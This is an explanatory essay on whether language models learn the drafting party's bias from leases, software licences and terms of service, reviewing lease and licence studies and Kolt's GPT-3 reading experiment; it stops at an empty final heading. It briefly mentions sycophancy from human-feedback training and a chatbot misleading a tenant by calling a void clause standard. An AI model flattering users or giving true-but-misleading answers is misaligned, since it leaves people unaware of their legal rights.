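# Do Language Models Learn the Drafter's Bias from Standard Contracts?

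## What does it mean for a model to learn a contract drafter's side?

A standard contract is a set of terms that one party prepares in advance and offers to everyone it deals with. Most leases, employment agreements, loan documents and websites' terms of service are standard contracts. Lawyers call the reused text boilerplate, and the party receiving it rarely negotiates or even reads it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from huge collections of text, which very probably include many standard contracts. People now ask these systems to explain contracts, draft them and advise on disputes about them. The worry is that a model trained on contracts that companies, landlords and employers wrote will learn to treat those parties' terms as normal, and will present them that way to users without being asked.

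Suppose a Massachusetts tenant's ceiling comes down after the landlord ignored a leak for a month. A clause in the lease exempts the landlord from liability for any loss or damage to the tenant's belongings, and the tenant pastes it into a chatbot and asks whether it is reasonable. People do take such disputes to chatbots. *Tenant Uses AI to Beat Down His Landlord in Court* (Wilkins, 2026) reports on a London man who used AI to draft his challenge to a rent rise of £17.92 a month and got a rent cut.

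### Common, lawful or fair

"Reasonable" could mean common, lawful, or fair, and the answer for this clause is different for each. It is fairly common. In Meirav Furth-Matzkin's *On the Surprising Use of Unenforceable and Misleading Clauses*, 16 of the 59 Massachusetts leases that dealt with the landlord's liability excluded it even for the landlord's own negligence. The clause is not lawful, because the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 15* voids any lease provision that frees the landlord from liability for negligence or other misconduct. This makes the clause unenforceable, meaning that a court would refuse to apply it even though it is in the contract. Whether it is fair is debatable. The landlord, not the tenant, controls the pipes, but a landlord might reply that tenants can insure their own belongings.

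A chatbot that tells a tenant "yes, clauses like this are standard in residential leases" is roughly right about how common they are, but its answer may lead the tenant to drop a valid claim. The tenant is unlikely to notice the problem. Furth-Matzkin argues that people tend to assume lease terms are valid because they see no other reason for a well-informed landlord to include them.

Sometimes it is legitimate to mix the senses. The London tenant argued from the rents of similar flats nearby, so what was common was part of his legal case. Ordinary usage mixes them too. Arbel, in *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), writes that people judging reasonableness usually rely on a sense of what was said, whether the outcome is acceptable and what courts would do. Frequency is not on that list, but Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe found that people's idea of what is "normal" combines the average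 with the ideal, and Tobia (2026), in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, concludes that the lay idea of the reasonable is a similar hybrid. Miller and Perry (2012), in *The Reasonable Person*, hold that only normative definitions, which rest on an ethical commitment and not on observed practice, are logically acceptable. Both positions can be right, since Tobia describes how people use the word and Miller and Perry ask how the law should define it. But if Tobia is right, the human writing that models learn from already contains the slide from "usual" to "fine", apart from anything in the contracts.

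The law has a similar problem. The American Law Institute's restatement of consumer contract law, an influential summary for judges, directs courts to read standard terms in line with the consumer's reasonable expectations. But Arbel and Hoffman (2026) point out in *Generative Gap Filling* that consumers form those expectations from the contracts they already live under. If asked what term would reasonably fill a gap, consumers are unlikely to name one that protects them.

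### Why the drafter is usually a repeat player

The standard account of who writes the forms comes from the legal scholar Marc Galanter's 1974 article, *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*. Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer, in *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?*, call it perhaps the most influential article ever published in the field of law and society. Galanter divides the people who use courts into repeat players and one-shot players (his term is "one-shotters"). A repeat player, such as an insurer or a finance company, fights many similar cases, has little at stake in any one of them and can plan for the long run. A one-shot player, such as an accident victim or a divorcing spouse, rarely goes to court, and their claim is often either very large for them or too small to be worth the cost of pursuing. The division can be extended from lawsuits to deals, since a large landlord signs leases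 every week while a tenant may sign one every few years.

Galanter lists several advantages of repeat play, the most relevant here being that a repeat player (RP) can use experience to structure the next transaction: "It is the RP who writes the form contract." After a bad dispute over a leak, a landlord with 500 flats can change the wording of 500 leases, while the tenant can at most remember to look for the clause next time.

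Repeat players can also play for rules, spending money now to improve the law that will govern their later cases. They can do this by lobbying or by choosing which cases reach a judgment. Galanter borrows an example from Stewart Macaulay's study of car manufacturers and their dealers. A manufacturer could afford to spend $40,000 of lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000, because a favourable reading of the statute would guide its future conduct. Where the facts favoured the dealer, the manufacturer could offer a settlement to avoid a ruling, and the dealer would accept because he wanted money and had little use for a precedent. Galanter therefore expects precedent to favour repeat players. If so, a model that learned contract law from reported cases as well as from contracts would encounter some of the same bias in both.

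Galanter offers all this as conjecture. He notes that legal tradition, outside ideas and judges' own preferences also shape rules, and that repeat players are not always rich. His counterexample is the destitute alcoholic who is in court again and again and gains nothing by it. The reverse case matters more for contracts. Someone who lets out a single flat is hardly a repeat player, but may well use a form from a commercial publisher or a landlords' association. Furth-Matzkin notes that publishers have a motive to slant their leases toward landlords, because landlords buy them. A small landlord who uses such a form can therefore get a repeat player's drafting.

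One-shot players do win rules that favour them, and *Section 15* is an example. Galanter uses "penetration" to describe whether such a rule changes what happens in practice. He expects rules that favour one-shot players to penetrate less well, since the people they protect seldom have the knowledge or money to insist on them. The void clause in those 16 leases fits that expectation. It also means that someone reading the statutes would learn different things about a landlord's liability than someone reading actual leases.

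### How training teaches a model what is usual

A language model's basic task is to predict the next word. *Predicting Consumer Contracts* (Kolt, 2022) explains this using the simplest method, counting. One can estimate how likely "difficult" is to follow "many legal questions concerning contracts are" by dividing the number of times it does so in a large collection of text by the number of times the phrase occurs. Counting fails for phrases that the collection does not contain, so modern models use neural networks, which represent words by numbers that capture their meaning. Since "contract" and "agreement" get similar numbers, what the model learns about one carries over to the other.

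Pre-training is the first and largest stage. The model predicts each next word in a vast body of text and adjusts its internal numbers to make the actual word more probable next time. Suppose the text contains 100 leases with the words "the landlord is not liable for loss or damage". In 70 of them the sentence stops there, and in the other 30 it continues "unless caused by the landlord's negligence". Let q be the probability the model gives to the sentence stopping. The training penalty is −ln q when the sentence stops and −ln(1 − q) when it continues. The average penalty is 0.69 when q is 0.5 and 0.93 when q is 0.95. It is lowest, at 0.61, when q is 0.7, the share found in the leases, whether or not the shorter sentence is legally valid in Massachusetts.

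The model's output then depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word. At a temperature of zero, the model always chooses the most likely word. In the example, it would leave the negligence exception out of every draft, although only 70% of the leases leave it out.

The example also leaves out that a model's predictions depend on context. The most likely text after the opening lines of a lease is more of the lease, but after a question on a tenants' advice page it may well be a warning that the clause is void. A model can learn both patterns, and a worried tenant's message looks more like the question on the advice page. So pre-training on one-sided leases does not by itself determine what the chatbot will tell the tenant.

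Post-training comes next and turns a text predictor into a model that answers questions. Developers show the model examples of good answers, reward it for answers that people or other models rate highly, or train it to follow written principles. This stage could work against the drafter's terms, for instance if raters reward answers that mention state law, or entrench them, if raters without legal training prefer a short, confident "yes, that's standard". It may also introduce new biases. Arbel and Hoffman cite research that traces sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, to training on human feedback. Sycophancy would tilt the answer toward the person asking, who here is the tenant.

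Researchers disagree about whether learning what is usual counts as a fault. Kolt quotes the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg, who sees good reasons for a model of language use to reflect how people actually use language. But Laura Weidinger and colleagues warn that such a model can lock in the norms of one community at one moment. For contracts, the answer depends largely on the task. Anyone studying what leases contain needs a model that gets the 70% right, while the tenant with the fallen ceiling needs to know about *Section 15*.

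### What counts as a partisan default

A model default is whatever a model assumes, writes or recommends when the user has not said whose side to take or which term they want. A partisan default favours one kind of party. The definition covers the model's behaviour, whatever its cause.

A chatbot that misreads a 30-day notice period as 14 days has made an ordinary error, even if it happens to cost the tenant money. A single answer can't reveal a partisan default, which appears over many answers when the mistakes and guesses consistently favor the same party. Researchers can look for it with a mirrored test, a pair of prompts that are identical except that the parties swap roles. The results need careful interpretation because the law itself is not symmetrical. *Section 15* protects tenants from landlords but not the reverse, so a correct pair of answers about it should differ.

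Advocacy on request is also different from learning the drafter's side. A landlord's lawyer who asks for the most protective lease the law allows should get one. If a user types only "write me a lease" and gets the same document, the model has a partisan default. A model cannot avoid defaults, since a lease has to assign the cost of a burst pipe to somebody. It needs a baseline, usually the rule the law would apply if the contract didn't address the issue. A term is one-sided if it shifts rights or risks in the drafter's favor compared with that rule. This baseline is workable, but if Galanter is right that repeat players try to shape legal rules to their advantage, some of the law's own defaults already favor them.

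Learning the drafter's side is hardest to distinguish from accurate reporting. Sometimes the law or the market does favour the landlord, and reporting this is not partisan. But a true statement can mislead when it answers a different question from the one the user asked, as when a tenant asks about their rights and is told "that's standard". It can also mislead by omission. Furth-Matzkin put lease clauses that disclose the law selectively in a separate category, because they set out the landlord's remedies and leave out the tenant's. A chatbot's answer could mislead in the same way even if every sentence in it were correct.

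### The hypothesis in four links

Kolt put forward an early version of the hypothesis in 2022, as one possible explanation for wrong answers that OpenAI's GPT-3 gave about terms of service. Company lawyers typically draft such documents to favour the company, and the model may have reproduced the slant. Spelled out in full, the argument needs four things to be true:

1. Standard contracts lean toward the party that drafts them.
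2. Developers train models on a large amount of this text.
3. Models learn the drafters' terms as the usual terms.
4. When users ask for help, models present the usual term as the reasonable one.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. The lean may be weak or absent where two repeat players bargain with each other, as a manufacturer and its supplier do, so a collection made up largely of negotiated commercial contracts could fail to favor one side consistently. Researchers largely have to infer how much a model was exposed to standard contracts. Kolt reasoned that GPT-3's training data, 82% of it web pages, was likely to include many terms of service, but he had no count of them. Boilerplate is also repetitive, so a developer who removes duplicate pages from the data would remove a good deal of it.

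Even a model trained on plenty of one-sided text might learn more than that the terms are usual. From statutes, judgments and tenants' guides that discuss the same clauses, it could learn that landlords include this clause and courts refuse to apply it. A model that has learned exactly how common the clause is may still correctly tell the tenant that it is common and void. Post-training can most directly change whether the model infers that a usual term is reasonable.

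A model could also side with the drafter by default for reasons other than its training data. Kolt raises two possibilities for GPT-3. The contract excerpt in the prompt mostly favoured the company, and that alone may have biased the answers toward the company, or the questions about consumer-friendly clauses may have been harder.

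## How one-sided are the contracts that companies and landlords write?

Researchers have compared large numbers of standard contracts with the law and found that most of the software licences and American leases they studied favour the party that drafted them. The harm these terms cause is harder to determine, because firms don't always enforce them and customers may get lower prices in return.

### Software licences

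In *What's in a Standard Form Contract?*, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler (2007) collected 647 software licences from various markets and recorded their terms on matters such as warranties, liability, transfer, support and disputes. She measured bias by comparing these terms with the usual baseline, the rules that the law supplies when a contract is silent.

The simplest measure of this kind adds up a score for each term in the contract. A term scores −1 if it leaves the buyer worse off than the law's default rule, 0 if it matches that rule and +1 if it leaves the buyer better off. Suppose a software licence disclaims the implied warranty (the law's unwritten promise that goods work for their ordinary purpose), caps the damages a buyer can claim and forbids the buyer to transfer the software. It also offers free technical support, which the law doesn't require. This licence scores −3 + 1 = −2.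 A licence that doesn't address any of these four points scores 0, because the default rules then apply.

Marotta-Wurgler found that almost all the licences favoured the software company on balance. Her index is a simple sum, so it counts a ban on transfer as heavily as a cap on damages, even if buyers lose far more from the cap. It is therefore better evidence of which side the licences favour than of how much buyers lose.

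Larger firms offered more one-sided terms, and so did younger firms when compared with older ones of similar size. Business buyers and ordinary consumers got similar terms. In *Competition and the Quality of Standard Form Contracts*, Marotta-Wurgler reports that firms with high and low market shares also offered consumers similar terms, so the bias doesn't seem to come mainly from monopolists. Competitive sellers may have settled on the cheapest arrangement, or buyers may not compare terms, and either would produce the same licences.

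A term can also favour the drafter without doing the customer much harm. In *"Unfair" Dispute Resolution Clauses* (2007), Marotta-Wurgler studied clauses that set which state's law and courts apply to a dispute, and found no sign that they caused hardship for consumers. Vendors usually picked their home state for convenience, and used such clauses less often than critics had feared.

Marotta-Wurgler's later work, which followed licences from 2003 to 2010, found that the average licence became several hundred words longer and more favourable to the seller, though most licences changed no important term. Marotta-Wurgler and Dari-Mattiacci (2019) offer a theory of which terms firms revise, based on what a firm can learn from each. In their theory, a firm that gives a warranty soon finds out what claims cost, while a firm that disclaims it saves money at once but never learns whether offering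 it would have been profitable. In licences from 246 firms, terms of this kind were several times more likely to change later if the firm had started with the version that gave it information. This might be one reason disclaimers last, since a firm that starts with one gets little information that would make it reconsider.

### Leases in Boston and Philadelphia

Leases allow a stricter test than software licences, because many of the rules protecting tenants are mandatory. A lease clause that contradicts a mandatory rule is unenforceable as well as one-sided.

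Furth-Matzkin found at least one unenforceable or misleading clause in 69 of the 70 Boston-area leases described earlier. Because "misleading" is a broad category, the number of leases with at least one clearly unenforceable clause is more informative. *The Harmful Effects of Unenforceable Contract Terms* (Furth-Matzkin, 2019) reports 51 such leases, or 73%. Most of the rights that Massachusetts law guarantees to tenants appeared in none of the leases.

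David Hoffman and Strezhnev (2021), in *Leases as Forms*, used a far larger sample of about 170,000 leases that Philadelphia landlords had attached to eviction filings between 2005 and 2019. They converted the scans to text and searched for wording typical of four clauses. The table shows each clause's status under Pennsylvania law and how often it appeared in private, unsubsidized leases, except that the figure for as-is clauses covers all the leases. That figure comes from an opinion piece in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) that one of the study's authors co-wrote.

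| Clause | What it does | Status in Pennsylvania | Share of leases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exculpatory | Frees the landlord from liability for negligence | Nearly always unenforceable | About 60% |
| As-is | Gives up the tenant's right to a habitable home | Usually unenforceable | About half |
| Holdover penalty | Charges extra, often a multiple of the rent, if the tenant stays on | Probably unenforceable in most cases | 12% |
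| Notice waiver | Lets the landlord start an eviction without the usual 15 to 30 days' notice | Probably lawful | 67% |

About 79% of these leases had at least one of the four clauses, and 10% had all four. The true shares may be somewhat higher, because the search was more likely to miss a clause in a badly scanned lease than to report one that wasn't there. A very one-sided term can still bind the tenant. For example, the most common of the four clauses, the notice waiver, is probably lawful.

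Hoffman and Strezhnev also found that the leases got worse for tenants over time. They attribute much of the change to shared forms, which are templates that landlords' associations and websites supply to many landlords at little or no cost. Shared forms were more likely than landlords' own leases to contain each of the four clauses, and the share of leases that used them rose from about 34% in 2000 to 43% in 2019. The forms that gained users also tended to be harsher than those that lost them. Holdover penalties were very rare before 2010 but then spread quickly, partly because the Pennsylvania Association of Realtors added one to its 2013 form.

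Landlords hardly ever varied the lease from tenant to tenant. The clauses were more common in expensive flats and in richer, whiter neighbourhoods, the opposite of what one would expect if landlords imposed them on the tenants least able to refuse. Many landlords may not think about the wording. Hoffman and Strezhnev cite an unpublished student paper by Nora Crawford, who interviewed the lawyer behind a widely used Philadelphia form. He told her that landlords treat the lease "like the Bible" and won't change its terms. But he had deliberately dropped the realtors' language about tenants' remedies, because his clients didn't want him to "tell the other side how to sue us".

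Both samples have gaps. Hoffman and Strezhnev studied only leases from tenancies that ended up in eviction court, which overrepresent poorer tenants. They argue that these leases are typical of poorer Philadelphians' leases, partly because the rents closely match census figures for the same neighbourhoods. Furth-Matzkin found her leases through a chain of contacts, and students supplied a third of them. The basic finding is more credible because two such different samples both contained so many unenforceable clauses.

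The Boston and Philadelphia studies reached different conclusions about forms, though. In Boston, commercial forms had fewer unenforceable clauses than other leases, which Furth-Matzkin attributes to more careful drafting. The Philadelphia result is based on far more leases, but it may not hold in other cities. The difference matters for language models because shared forms are probably the leases with the most copies online.

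Leases don't have to include these clauses. Federal rules ban exculpatory clauses and notice waivers from public housing leases, and the city housing authority's leases contained essentially none of the four clauses. The Philadelphia Fair Lease Project, which grew out of the study, offers private landlords a model lease that Penn Today calls fully legal.

### What a void clause does to tenants

An unenforceable clause would do little harm if tenants ignored it, so Furth-Matzkin tested whether they do in three experiments with Massachusetts residents. Participants imagined renting a flat in Boston and signed one of three leases, identical except for one clause. In one lease the landlord accepted liability for negligence, in another the landlord disclaimed it, which is void in Massachusetts, and the third did not mention it. Participants then read that the landlord had ignored a leaking roof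 for two months and that rainwater had damaged their television, which would cost $200 to repair.

In the first experiment, researchers asked 397 people what they would do. In the second, they offered 105 people a $2 bonus for correctly answering whether the landlord had to pay, and let them look up the answer.

| Response | Lease accepts liability | Lease is silent | Lease disclaims liability |
|---|---|---|---|
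| Would simply pay for the repair (first experiment) | 2% | 16% | 23% |
| Would contact the landlord (first experiment) | 71% | 48% | 42% |
| Searched the web (second experiment) | 66% | 91% | 57% |
| Said the landlord must pay (second experiment) | 89% | 72% | 32% |

What people would do differed most between a lease that states the tenant's right and the other two leases, one silent on the right and one with a void disclaimer. Adding the disclaimer to the silent lease modestly raised the share who would simply pay, from 16% to 23%, and the third experiment found a similar rise, from 13% to 22%. The disclaimer had a much bigger effect on what people believed the law to be. It also made them less likely to check, and checking only partly helped. Among people who read the disclaimer, 52% of those who searched the web got the answer right, against 6% of those who didn't. Those who chose to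 search may have differed from the rest from the start, and most spent ten minutes or less searching.

In the third experiment, researchers told half of the 405 tenants plainly that a landlord must make repairs and cannot disclaim liability for negligence. Among the tenants who were told this, intentions no longer differed significantly between the leases. A short, accurate statement of the law was enough, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes a chatbot could help.

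These disputes were imagined, and a real tenant with a ruined television would presumably try harder. But in an earlier survey by Furth-Matzkin, 51% of tenants who had had a problem with their rental said it led them to look at the lease. Marotta-Wurgler (2018) titled a review of the Boston lease study *When Reading the Fine Print is Actually Worse for Consumers*. Reading this clause does seem worse for tenants than not reading it, at least if they stop reading there.

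### The terms of AI services

The companies that make chatbots also write standard contracts. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) analysed the terms of six services (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat) as they stood on 6 November 2025. They read 21 documents from an EU consumer's point of view. Two people separately answered 59 questions about each service's terms, and an adjudicator helped them resolve disagreements.

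The six contracts hardly differed on the main points. None gave any assurance of accuracy or performance, even to paying customers, and all allowed the company to change the service without notice. All made users solely responsible for both what they type in and what the model produces. Users who broke the rules could lose their accounts. Pandit and colleagues object that users can't control an output the way the company can, since the company trains the model, adds hidden instructions to the user's request and runs the filters.

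Of the six services, only DeepSeek let users train other models on its outputs. But it also applied Chinese law to all users, while the other five accepted that consumers' local law applies.

This study has no index like Marotta-Wurgler's, so it can't show whether AI services' terms are more one-sided than software companies' were in 2007. According to the study, much of what it found, such as the warranty disclaimers, is probably widespread in other online terms. Three of the companies have since updated their terms or policies, though a preliminary check suggested that several of the main problems remain.

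### Two legal tests of unfairness

Lawyers have more precise ways to judge whether a term is unfair. The clause in the Massachusetts tenant's lease that frees the landlord from liability, even for negligence, illustrates two of them.

In the EU, Directive 93/13/EEC covers contract terms that a business sets in advance and a consumer cannot negotiate. According to Pandit and colleagues, a term is unfair under Article 3(1) if it is contrary to good faith and causes a significant imbalance in the parties' rights and obligations, to the consumer's detriment. Good faith means dealing openly and not exploiting the consumer's inexperience or weak bargaining position.

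Suppose a company that lets flats in Dublin uses the clause. A landlord who ignored a leak would otherwise have to pay for the tenant's ruined television, but the clause makes the tenant bear the loss. The imbalance is large because the tenant still owes the full rent, must still pay for any damage to the flat, and gets no matching right in return. The company also knows that few tenants will bargain over the clause or realise that it covers negligence, which bears on good faith. As a guide, the directive's annex lists terms that may be unfair, including those that limit a consumer's legal rights when the business performs inadequately. A court would probably find the clause unfair, in which case it would not bind the tenant. Pandit and colleagues apply the same test to the AI services. They call DeepSeek's choice of Chinese law unfair and several of the other terms potentially unfair.

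American courts can refuse to enforce an unconscionable term, and FindLaw explains that in a lease this holds even if the tenant signed it. Judges generally look for unfairness in how the contract was made, such as hidden wording or the lack of a real choice, and for terms that are unreasonably harsh on one side. Most courts require some of each, and many accept less of one if there is more of the other.

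Here the same clause is harder to judge. The landlord offered the lease on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, but the tenant could have read it and might have rented elsewhere. The clause itself is harsh, though a judge might give some weight to the fact that the tenant could have bought insurance. Often a more specific rule makes the question unnecessary, as in Massachusetts and usually in Pennsylvania. In a 2011 case on which Furth-Matzkin based her experiments, plaster from a leaking ceiling fell into a tenant's eye, and Massachusetts's highest court held the landlord liable despite the disclaimer in the lease.

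Neither test depends on how common a clause is. American judges may hear evidence about ordinary business practice, but a common clause can still be unenforceable. Most private Philadelphia leases, for example, contain an exculpatory clause that is almost never enforceable.

### Do customers get lower prices in return?

Economists have a serious defence of one-sided terms. A warranty costs the seller money, so a seller who leaves it out can charge less, and some customers would rather have the discount. If competition is strong, sellers who keep the savings will lose business to those who pass them on. On the "informed minority" hypothesis, this works even if only a few customers read the contract carefully, because sellers who offer bad terms lose those customers to competitors.

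Lucian Bebchuk and Richard Posner argue in *One-Sided Contracts in Competitive Consumer Markets* (2006) that one-sided contracts protect firms against customers who make dishonest claims, which courts can't always tell from honest ones. A firm that cares about its reputation will want to treat honest customers well whatever the contract requires, so those customers get better treatment than the text promises.

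Suppose a landlord has 100 flats. Each year ten tenants make honest claims and five make false claims that a court would believe, all for $400. If the lease makes the landlord liable, the claims cost $6,000 a year, or $60 a flat. With a one-sided lease, the landlord can pay the ten honest claims and refuse the rest, which costs $40 a flat. If competition makes the landlord pass on the saving, every honest tenant pays $20 a year less in rent and loses nothing. But if the landlord has no reputation to protect, nothing stops them from refusing all fifteen claims, and then the tenants with honest claims lose $4,000 in total.

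The informed minority is tiny. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, found that only one or two in every 1,000 people shopping for software online opened the licence, and most of those read little of it. An earlier draft used browsing data from 45,091 households at 66 software companies. A minority that small seems unlikely to push sellers to offer better terms, though perhaps it could in some markets. The legal scholar Richard Craswell argues that when buyers know little about terms, each seller has an incentive to make them worse.

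There is also little evidence of the discount. Hoffman and Strezhnev know of no study that finds that ordinary contract terms affect prices, except for a few terms that customers notice, such as warranties and interest rates. In Philadelphia, the worse leases came with higher rents. That doesn't support the defence, but tenants may still have got a discount, because expensive flats differ from cheap ones in many other ways.

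The defence is weakest for unenforceable terms. If a court would make the landlord pay anyway, the clause shifts the cost only to tenants who don't know their rights, so they pay for any saving. The defence is stronger for lawful terms, and a disclaimer in cheap software may well be a fair trade.

### When firms are kinder than their contracts

Bebchuk and Posner's argument also depends on whether firms are lenient in practice, and some are. *City Spotlight* (2023), which draws on interviews with 71 landlords and property managers in the Philadelphia area between 2017 and 2019, found that small landlords worked with tenants to avoid evictions. Hoffman and Strezhnev studied leases from the same city and some of the same years, but only from cases where the landlord filed for eviction, so their sample can't show how often landlords are lenient. In an interview for NYU Law's *Focusing on the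 Fine Print*, Marotta-Wurgler likewise says that many small businesses aren't trying to get everything they can out of their contracts.

This evidence is about general attitudes and avoiding eviction, and doesn't show that landlords pay for ruined televisions when the lease says they don't have to. Firms can also withdraw leniency, and may not extend it to everyone equally. Hoffman and Strezhnev found that Black tenants in mostly white neighbourhoods were more likely than white tenants there to have leases allowing eviction over drugs or crime. The landlord can choose when to use such a clause, so these tenants depend more on the landlord's goodwill.

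Firms can also be harsher than their contracts. *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire?*, by Hoffman, reports that less than 1% of Americans whose insurers denied in-network claims under Affordable Care Act health plans in 2023 appealed, and that most who did won. Many people with good claims probably never appealed. Hoffman expects that as AI makes it cheap to argue over a contract's wording, outcomes will depend less on the text and more on the firm's discretion, on procedure, and on whether a regulator or small claims court is available to back up a complaint.

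The written terms can therefore overstate how harshly a firm behaves. When a landlord quietly waives a late fee, the lease stays the same, so a model trained only on contracts couldn't learn about the waiver. Online reviews and tenants' forums record some of this behaviour, but nobody has shown how much of it a model trained on the wider web learns. If a chatbot treats the liability clause as final, the tenant could lose a legal claim and also the chance of being paid just by asking. Furth-Matzkin's participants were less likely to plan on contacting the landlord after reading the void clause.

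## Do models misread the clauses that protect consumers?

Contracts that favour the company overall usually have some clauses that protect the customer, such as a promise not to charge without consent. A model that has learned the usual pattern of these contracts might misread such clauses because they break it. Kolt first tested this directly in the 2022 study of GPT-3, and found that the model was much less accurate on clauses that protect the customer than on clauses that favour the company. But this difference is based on a small number of answers, and much stronger models have since replaced GPT-3.

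### The experiment

Kolt, a lawyer by training, wrote 200 yes/no questions about the terms of service of 20 of the most visited American websites, ten for each. One asks whether a user can sue Zoom in a small claims court, and the correct answer is yes. For each question, Kolt gave GPT-3 an instruction to answer yes or no, an excerpt from the terms averaging about 450 words, and the question. He set the temperature to zero and asked each question once.

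Kolt also sorted the questions by whom the clause favours:

- 110 were about pro-company clauses, such as YouTube's refusal to take responsibility for links to other websites.
- 45 were about pro-consumer clauses, such as the New York Times's promise not to charge readers without their agreement.
- 45 were about neutral clauses, such as the minimum age for a Yahoo account.

The correct answer was whatever the terms provide, whether or not a court would enforce them, so the experiment tests only reading. A model with a perfect score could still tell the Massachusetts tenant that the landlord owes nothing, since that is what the lease provides.

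The version of GPT-3 in this experiment had also gone through only pre-training, so its answers are better evidence of what a model learns from text than of how a modern, post-trained chatbot would reply.

### What GPT-3 got wrong

GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly. Always answering "no" would have scored 55%, and GPT-3 scored 60.5% when Kolt withheld the contract, so it was using the text. But its accuracy depended heavily on the type of clause.

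| Clause favours | Questions | Correct | Accuracy | Average score, counting confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 110 | 92 | 84% | 25.0 |
| Neither side | 45 | 35 | 78% | 22.7 |
| The consumer | 45 | 27 | 60% | 6.6 |

Accuracy on pro-consumer questions was about 24 points lower than on pro-company questions and 18 points lower than on neutral ones. The last column also accounts for the model's confidence. If GPT-3 gives "yes" a probability of 43% and "no" 29%, it answers "yes" and scores +43 if it is right or −43 if it is wrong, so confident errors lower the score most. Six of the ten worst errors were on pro-consumer questions, which made up less than a quarter of the test. Across the whole test, GPT-3 tended to be more confident when it was right, but Kolt found no such relationship on the pro-consumer questions, so a consumer could not have used the model's confidence to tell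 which of those answers to doubt.

Kolt used a regression, which estimates the effect of one feature while holding others constant, to check whether the pro-consumer questions were harder for some other reason. The regression controlled for whether the question named the company, how long the excerpt was, how readable it was, and how much wording it shared with the question. With these held constant, pro-consumer questions scored 17.0 points below neutral ones, with a standard error of 5.9. The raw difference in the table is 16.1 points, so the four controls explain none of it. The difference was also significant under two other measures of confidence. Kolt warns that some feature outside the regression could still be responsible.

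One of GPT-3's confident errors was about Disney's terms. Kolt asked whether any "potential exceptions" would allow a user to copy a Disney product. The terms permit copying if Disney consents, so the right answer is yes, but GPT-3 answered no. Kolt counts this as an anti-consumer error because it hides a possible permission. It's a rather weak example, since a user who believed GPT-3 would have lost very little. The clause mostly bans copying, and Kolt admits in a footnote that Disney may not be quick to consent.

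Another error on Kolt's list looks more harmful. GPT-3 answered that Google would not help users who think someone has used their content without permission, but Google says in its terms that it will. A photographer who believed GPT-3 might never report the copying.

### How firm is the gap?

GPT-3 answered 27 of the 45 pro-consumer questions correctly. If it had done as well on them as on the pro-company questions, it would have answered about 38 correctly, so the 24-point gap amounts to about 11 answers. Kolt's counts give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 40 points, so the gap is probably not due to chance, but it could be much smaller or larger than 24 points. The gap between pro-consumer and neutral questions is only eight answers, and on accuracy alone it falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. The regression is better evidence for that difference because it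 also uses the model's confidence. All these calculations treat the 200 questions as independent, although each contract supplied ten of them.

A bigger concern is that one person wrote all the questions, decided the right answers and classified the clauses. Kolt acknowledges that another lawyer might answer or classify some of them differently. GPT-3 got 18 pro-consumer questions wrong. If a second lawyer moved five of them to the neutral group, perhaps starting with the Disney question, accuracy would be 67.5% on pro-consumer questions and 70% on neutral ones, nearly closing the gap. Accuracy on pro-consumer questions would still be 16 points lower than on pro-company ones. This is close to a worst case, since a second lawyer would presumably also move some questions that GPT-3 got right.

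The direction of the errors is also less clear than it looks from the percentages. GPT-3 got 18 pro-consumer questions wrong, but it also got 18 pro-company questions wrong. Suppose every wrong answer favours the other side, as in the Disney example. Then 110 of its answers to the 155 one-sided questions favoured the company (92 correct answers and 18 wrong ones), which matches the number of pro-company questions. On that assumption, GPT-3's answers overall didn't make the terms look more favourable to companies than they were.

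For an individual user, the errors were still lopsided. GPT-3 answered wrongly 40% of the time when the terms protected the consumer, but only 16% of the time when they favoured the company. A reader who can't follow a clause, and falls back on what such contracts usually provide, would make errors in this pattern. Guessing that the company wins is even a sensible way to maximise a test score, because it is right for 71% of the one-sided questions here, but it would mislead a consumer whose contract contains the exception. Kolt's result is therefore consistent with a model that has learned accurately how common one-sided terms are and relies on this too much when reading a particular clause.

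### Three explanations and how to tell them apart

Kolt offers three possible explanations and says the study can't decide between them.

**Training data.** There is some evidence that GPT-3 absorbed the slant of its training data. It did better on questions that named the company, and this gain was nearly as large as its drop on pro-consumer questions. Kolt suggests that the name probably helped the model recall what it had learned about that company. If so, its training influenced its answers even when it was given the contract. But if the model simply favored companies, we would also expect it to do better on pro-company questions than on neutral ones. After the controls, it did not do significantly better on any of the three measures, and it did significantly worse on one.

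**The surrounding text.** The mostly pro-company excerpt may have swayed GPT-3, whatever was in its training data.

The pro-consumer questions, or the clauses behind them, may have been harder. David Hoffman suggested to Kolt that companies may have litigated the clauses that protect companies more often, and made their wording clearer as a result. There is good evidence that the wording of the questions mattered. When Kolt rewrote all 200 in more formal language without changing their substance, accuracy fell from 77% to 68.5%, a net loss of 17 answers, compared with the 11 behind the main gap. Kolt couldn't control for each question's readability, because readability formulas are unreliable for such short texts. A habit of answering "no" could also have contributed if "yes" was more often the right answer to pro-consumer questions. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) uses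 legal yes/no tasks to study a related habit of agreeing.

Two changes to the experiment would separate these explanations: showing the model only the relevant clause, and adding a mirrored test in which a contract that favoured the company is rewritten to favour the customer.

| Explanation | If the model sees only the relevant clause | If the company and customer swap roles |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The gap remains | Errors move to the clauses that now favour the customer |
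| Surrounding text | The gap shrinks | Errors stay with the same clauses, which now favour the company |
| Harder questions | The gap remains | Errors stay with the same clauses, which now favour the company |

The results would be mixed if more than one explanation is true, which is possible. The swapped contracts would also read strangely (for example, users would reserve the right to suspend Google), and a model might make more errors for that reason alone. Kolt did not compare GPT-3 with human readers. Giving people the original questions would be a useful extra check, because they should also struggle with the pro-consumer questions if those are harder.

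The experiment also asked the questions without showing the model the contract. No surrounding text could influence the model then, so any remaining lean toward the company would have to come from its training or from the wording of the questions. But Kolt reports accuracy in that condition only for all 200 questions together.

### Scores since GPT-3

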